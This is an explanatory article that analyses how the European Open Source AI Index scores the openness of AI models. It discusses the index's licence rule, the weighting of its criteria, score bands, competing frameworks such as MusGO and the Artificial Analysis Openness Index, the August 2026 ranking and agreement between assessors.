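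Requiring an OSI-approved licence for data creates another difficulty. The OSI approves software licences, but datasets often use Creative Commons licences, which are not on its list. The index releases its own data under one of these, CC-BY 4.0. Taken literally, the rule would deny an open grade to a model whose maker had published all its training data under that same licence.

The published entries suggest that assessors do not apply the rule so literally. The licence note for Olmo 3.1 reads "Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved license" and links only to the model card. It omits the licences on the nine datasets and the two code repositories. The BloomZ note covers the code and the model but not the data, and the Llama 4 note mentions only Meta's licence. Three entries are a small sample, and assessors may have checked more than they wrote down. However, the Olmo 3.1 note shows only that the weights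 qualify, which the readme gives as an example of a partial grade.

This matters more for companies that disclose less than the Allen Institute. A company that releases its weights under Apache 2.0 but publishes no data or training code gets a partial grade for its licence under the full rule. It would get an open grade if assessors looked only at the licence on the weights.

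## Turning the grades into a score and reading it

Once an assessor has graded every criterion, anyone can add up the grades. In their 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave one point for an open grade, half a point for a partial grade and nothing for a closed one. They weighted all criteria equally, so the formula is short:

openness score = number of open grades + ½ × number of partial grades

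The highest possible score in the paper was 14. The index has since dropped the package and API criteria, so the highest would now be 12.

The site may no longer rank models this way. The August 2026 list puts models in order but shows no totals. The readme of the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database* defines the grades but gives no method for adding them up, and the index's record for CodeUp has no field for a total. The site offers "model scores" as a CSV download, which opens in a spreadsheet and is the place to look for an official total.

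The readme also does not explain how empty fields, which mark criteria that do not apply, affect the total. Suppose a model has eight open grades, two closed grades and two empty fields. If the empty fields count as zero, it scores 8 out of 12, or 67%. If they are left out, it scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. The formula in the paper is a plain sum, so an empty field would lower the score as much as a closed grade. The mirroring rule avoids the problem for models with no separate base model.

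### Two worked examples

CodeUp, the student-built code generator, is a convenient first example because its European Open Source AI Index record lists every grade. It has one open grade, nine partial grades and four closed grades, which gives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 points out of 14, or 39%.

AMD OLMo is a small code model that the chip manufacturer AMD trained on its own processors, following the Allen Institute's OLMo. The European Open Source AI Index describes it in an entry titled *AMD Llama Code*. The totals below are an interpretation of the notes in that entry, and the index has not published them.

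The notes are favourable on ten criteria: both kinds of data, both sets of weights, training code, code documentation, hardware architecture, model card, datasheet and licence. The assessors found no preprint, paper, package or API. Ten open grades and four closed ones give a score of 10 out of 14, or 71%.

Without the package and API criteria, AMD's ten points are out of 12 instead of 14, so its score rises from 71% to 83% although the company has released nothing new. A model whose ten open grades included package and API would fall from 71% to 67%. Anyone comparing scores from different years therefore needs to know which criteria went into each.

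The licence grade is open to dispute because the note cites only the Apache 2.0 licence on the model's own page, while the full rule also covers data and training code. A strict assessor might give a partial grade, which would lower the total to 9.5.

### What equal weighting does

Because the index weights its criteria equally, subjects with more criteria count for more in the score. Six of the twelve current criteria cover documentation, and two cover training data. A company earns as much for writing a good model card as for releasing its entire base training set, although a card takes far less work and carries much less legal risk.

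For example, the maker of a hypothetical Model A releases all the model's data, weights and code under open licences but documents none of it. The maker of a hypothetical Model B documents everything thoroughly and releases the weights, but withholds the data and code. Model B's licence earns a partial grade.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Data (two criteria) | 2 | 0 |
| Weights (two criteria) | 2 | 2 |
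| Training code | 1 | 0 |
| Documentation (six criteria) | 0 | 6 |
| Licence | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **6 out of 12 (50%)** | **8.5 out of 12 (71%)** |
| **Score with data weights tripled** | **10 out of 16 (63%)** | **8.5 out of 16 (53%)** |

With equal weights, Model B is well ahead even though nobody outside the company can inspect its data or repeat its training. Model A overtakes it if each of the two data criteria counts for more than 2.25 times as much as any other criterion. Tripling their weight is therefore enough, but doubling it gives Model A only 8 points to Model B's 8.5.

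Real models rarely have grades this uneven, since makers who publish datasets usually describe them too. But a model with a partial grade on every criterion would score 6 out of 12, the same as Model A, and would be much less useful to someone who wanted to rebuild it.

Even identical points for data can stand for different disclosures. Blankvoort, in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide that the index published in July 2026, distinguishes four things a maker can disclose:

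- a list of data sources, which helps people check who holds rights in the material
- the exact mixture of data, which helps with theoretical evaluation
- the filtering method, which helps with replication
- the full dataset, which helps open-source developers

The index accepts any one of these as satisfactory. This suggests that a complete list of sources can earn an open grade, though the definitions are unclear on this point. Model A might therefore have earned its two points for data by releasing terabytes of text or a few pages of source names. Blankvoort advises people who rely on an "open-data" model to check whether the disclosure meets their needs.

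Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights "for simplicity and transparency" and think the weights should depend on what the score is used for. The index publishes each grade with its evidence, so readers can recalculate the scores with different weights.

This is a good answer for a regulator or researcher who will do the calculations. Most visitors will probably look only at the site's ranking, which already reflects one set of weights. The site's filters help somewhat because they cover individual criteria, so a visitor who cares mainly about training data can start by filtering for it.

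### Bands and cut-offs

The founders describe two ways to simplify a score further. One is to divide the scale into bands, as the EU's energy labels do for fridges and washing machines. The simplest version has bands of equal width, but a regulator could set the boundaries to suit a particular purpose.

Bands are easy to read, but they hide differences within a band and exaggerate small differences at its edges. With five equal bands across the 12 points, the top band would start at 9.6. AMD OLMo would be in the top band with 10 points but in the second with 9.5, so its label would depend on how an assessor read one sentence about licences. The second band would also include Model B, which has 8.5 points and no open data.

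A single cut-off reduces the scale to open and closed, which the founders call a gross oversimplification. It also makes the result depend on the weights. With a cut-off at 60%, Model B passes and Model A fails under equal weights, but the results reverse if the data criteria count triple. A regulator who announces a minimum score therefore also needs to announce the weights to make clear which models qualify.

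### Other ways of combining the evidence

Adding up the grades lets a model make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) rules this out. Its scheme, led by the Linux Foundation, lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

| Class, lowest first | Main components that a maker must release |
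|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, training datasets, data-processing code and weights from earlier stages of training |

A model that lacks any required component does not reach the class. Nearly every component also needs an open licence, but training datasets may have any licence or none. White and colleagues match licences to the type of material, with OSI-approved licences for code and Creative Commons or similar licences for data and documents. This avoids the problem the index creates by asking for OSI-approved licences on datasets.

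White and colleagues consider classes more meaningful than a calculated index because makers can see from each class what to release next. However, very different models can get the same result. Neither Model A nor Model B would reach even Class III, since A has no report or cards and B has no published code for its architecture. Similarly, under the licence rule, White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" rather than open because of its Responsible AI Licence, while BLOOMZ, which is based on BLOOM, ranks third in the index.

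Another approach is to ask people in the field which criteria matter. For *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) adapted the founders' framework to music generators and surveyed 110 people connected with music information retrieval, the study of music by computer. Respondents rated the relevance of 11 criteria from 1 to 5. Code, training data and weights each received a median rating of 5, while package and API each received a 3. The proposed standard for an API had the full agreement of 39% of respondents, compared with 79% for weights.

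The researchers then settled on eight essential criteria and five desirable ones. They grade each essential criterion as closed, partial or open. For the desirable criteria, they record only whether an item, such as a datasheet or package, exists. The score uses only the essential criteria, with double weight for code, data and weights, and the desirable criteria are used only to break ties.

If a partial grade counts half, as in the index, Model A would score about 7 out of 11 on MusGO and Model B about 6.5, so A would be narrowly ahead. The change from the index comes mostly from MusGO giving more weight to code and less to documentation. Data contributes less to the change because its share is similar in both, at 2 of 11 points in MusGO and 2 of 12 in the index, which already counts base model data and end model data separately.

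The survey gives these weights a basis that equal weights lack, but Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge that the sample consisted largely of male academics in Europe and North America. Musicians might have cared more about an application they could use. In *MusGO*, a post on the index's site, Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) welcomed the work and wrote that the team was exploring how weights might differ between domains. The team later removed package and API from the index, the two criteria that respondents had rated lowest, but has not said whether the survey influenced the decision.

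Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own Openness Index on 1 December 2025. Like the European index, it adds up points, but it divides them differently. Artificial Analysis awards up to 6 points each for weights, data and methodology, and converts the total out of 18 to a scale from 0 to 100. Within each group, up to 3 points depend on what the maker discloses or gives access to, and up to 3 on licensing, which for methodology includes releasing the training code.

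Data therefore makes up a third of the score, twice its share in the European index, and written documentation counts for much less. Model A would earn at least 15 of the 18 points if its licences received full marks. Model B would earn at most 13, even if the assessor accepted its documentation as a complete guide to training.

No model had full marks at launch. OLMo scored highest with 89 (16 of the 18 points), and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 (12 points). The company says it does not assume that any particular score is best, because safety, competition and legal duties can be reasons to withhold something.

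OLMo does well under both this scheme and the European index, although they weight the evidence very differently. Doing well under both is better support for calling it open than ranking high in only one.

### The ranking of 27 August 2026

The European Open Source AI Index list of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, is first, followed by Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, BLOOMZ, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo are at the bottom. Lumo's place depends on the disputed decision to grade it as a single model.

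The list seems to cover only models that produce text. It leaves out AMD OLMo and CodeUp, which the index classes as code models, and it has no image generators. It also lags behind new releases. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis had reported on DeepSeek's V4 models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, but the August list still has DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Models from the same company can rank far apart. Meta's eight entries range from a speech recogniser in 16th place to Llama 3 in 117th.

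Exact ranks mean little in the middle of the list. Under the 2024 formula, scores go up in steps of half a point, so a model graded on 12 criteria can get one of only 25 totals, and many of the 123 entries must share a score. Mistral Large 3 is 96th, in a run of twelve models from XVERSE (90th) to BitNet (101st) whose names are in reverse alphabetical order. Several other long runs are ordered the same way. The most likely explanation is that the site sorts tied models by name, in which case Mistral Large 3 is rated as open as XVERSE. Such long ties also fit the 2024 formula, though they do not prove that the site still uses it.

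Small changes in grades can also affect a model's rank near the top. The index's post on performance classes, by Kalra (2025), shows the list from 3 July 2026, with Apertus in fourth place behind BLOOMZ and OLMo. By late August, Apertus was second. One criterion moving from closed to open could explain the rise.

The index uses three performance classes, separate from these places, to record how well a model works. According to Kalra, "Latest" is a small set of top models that the team chooses using a range of popular benchmarks. "Full" covers models with strong general abilities that do not necessarily lead the benchmarks. "Limited" covers small models for narrow tasks and older ones such as BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

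Kalra explains that benchmark scores change constantly and do not always reflect how useful a model is in practice, and that openness remains the index's main concern. Keeping openness and performance separate also prevents good test results from offsetting a low openness grade when the developer of a powerful model discloses little. Visitors therefore have to check both. AMD OLMo, for example, would have a high openness score, but the index puts it in the Limited class, and it may be a poor choice for demanding work.

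### Agreement between assessors

The value of a half-point difference also depends on whether two assessors would give the same grades. The index could test this by having two people grade the same models independently, then reporting how much more often they agreed than they would by chance. Neither the founders' paper nor the index's contribution guidelines mentions such a test, and none appears to have been published elsewhere.

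The index reviews contributions, which can catch mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a grade and its justification may accept a grade they would not have chosen themselves. MusGO has the same gap. One of its researchers graded each model, two others checked the grades, and the team settled differences by discussion, but Batlle-Roca and colleagues do not report how often the researchers disagreed.

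Assessors could interpret several of the definitions differently, particularly those for licences, datasheets and hardware architecture. If a second assessor gave AMD OLMo a partial grade on all three, its score would fall from 10 to 8.5, the same as Model B's. Until someone measures how closely assessors agree, a difference of a point or so doesn't show that one model is more open than another, unless a reader checks the evidence and confirms the grades behind it.
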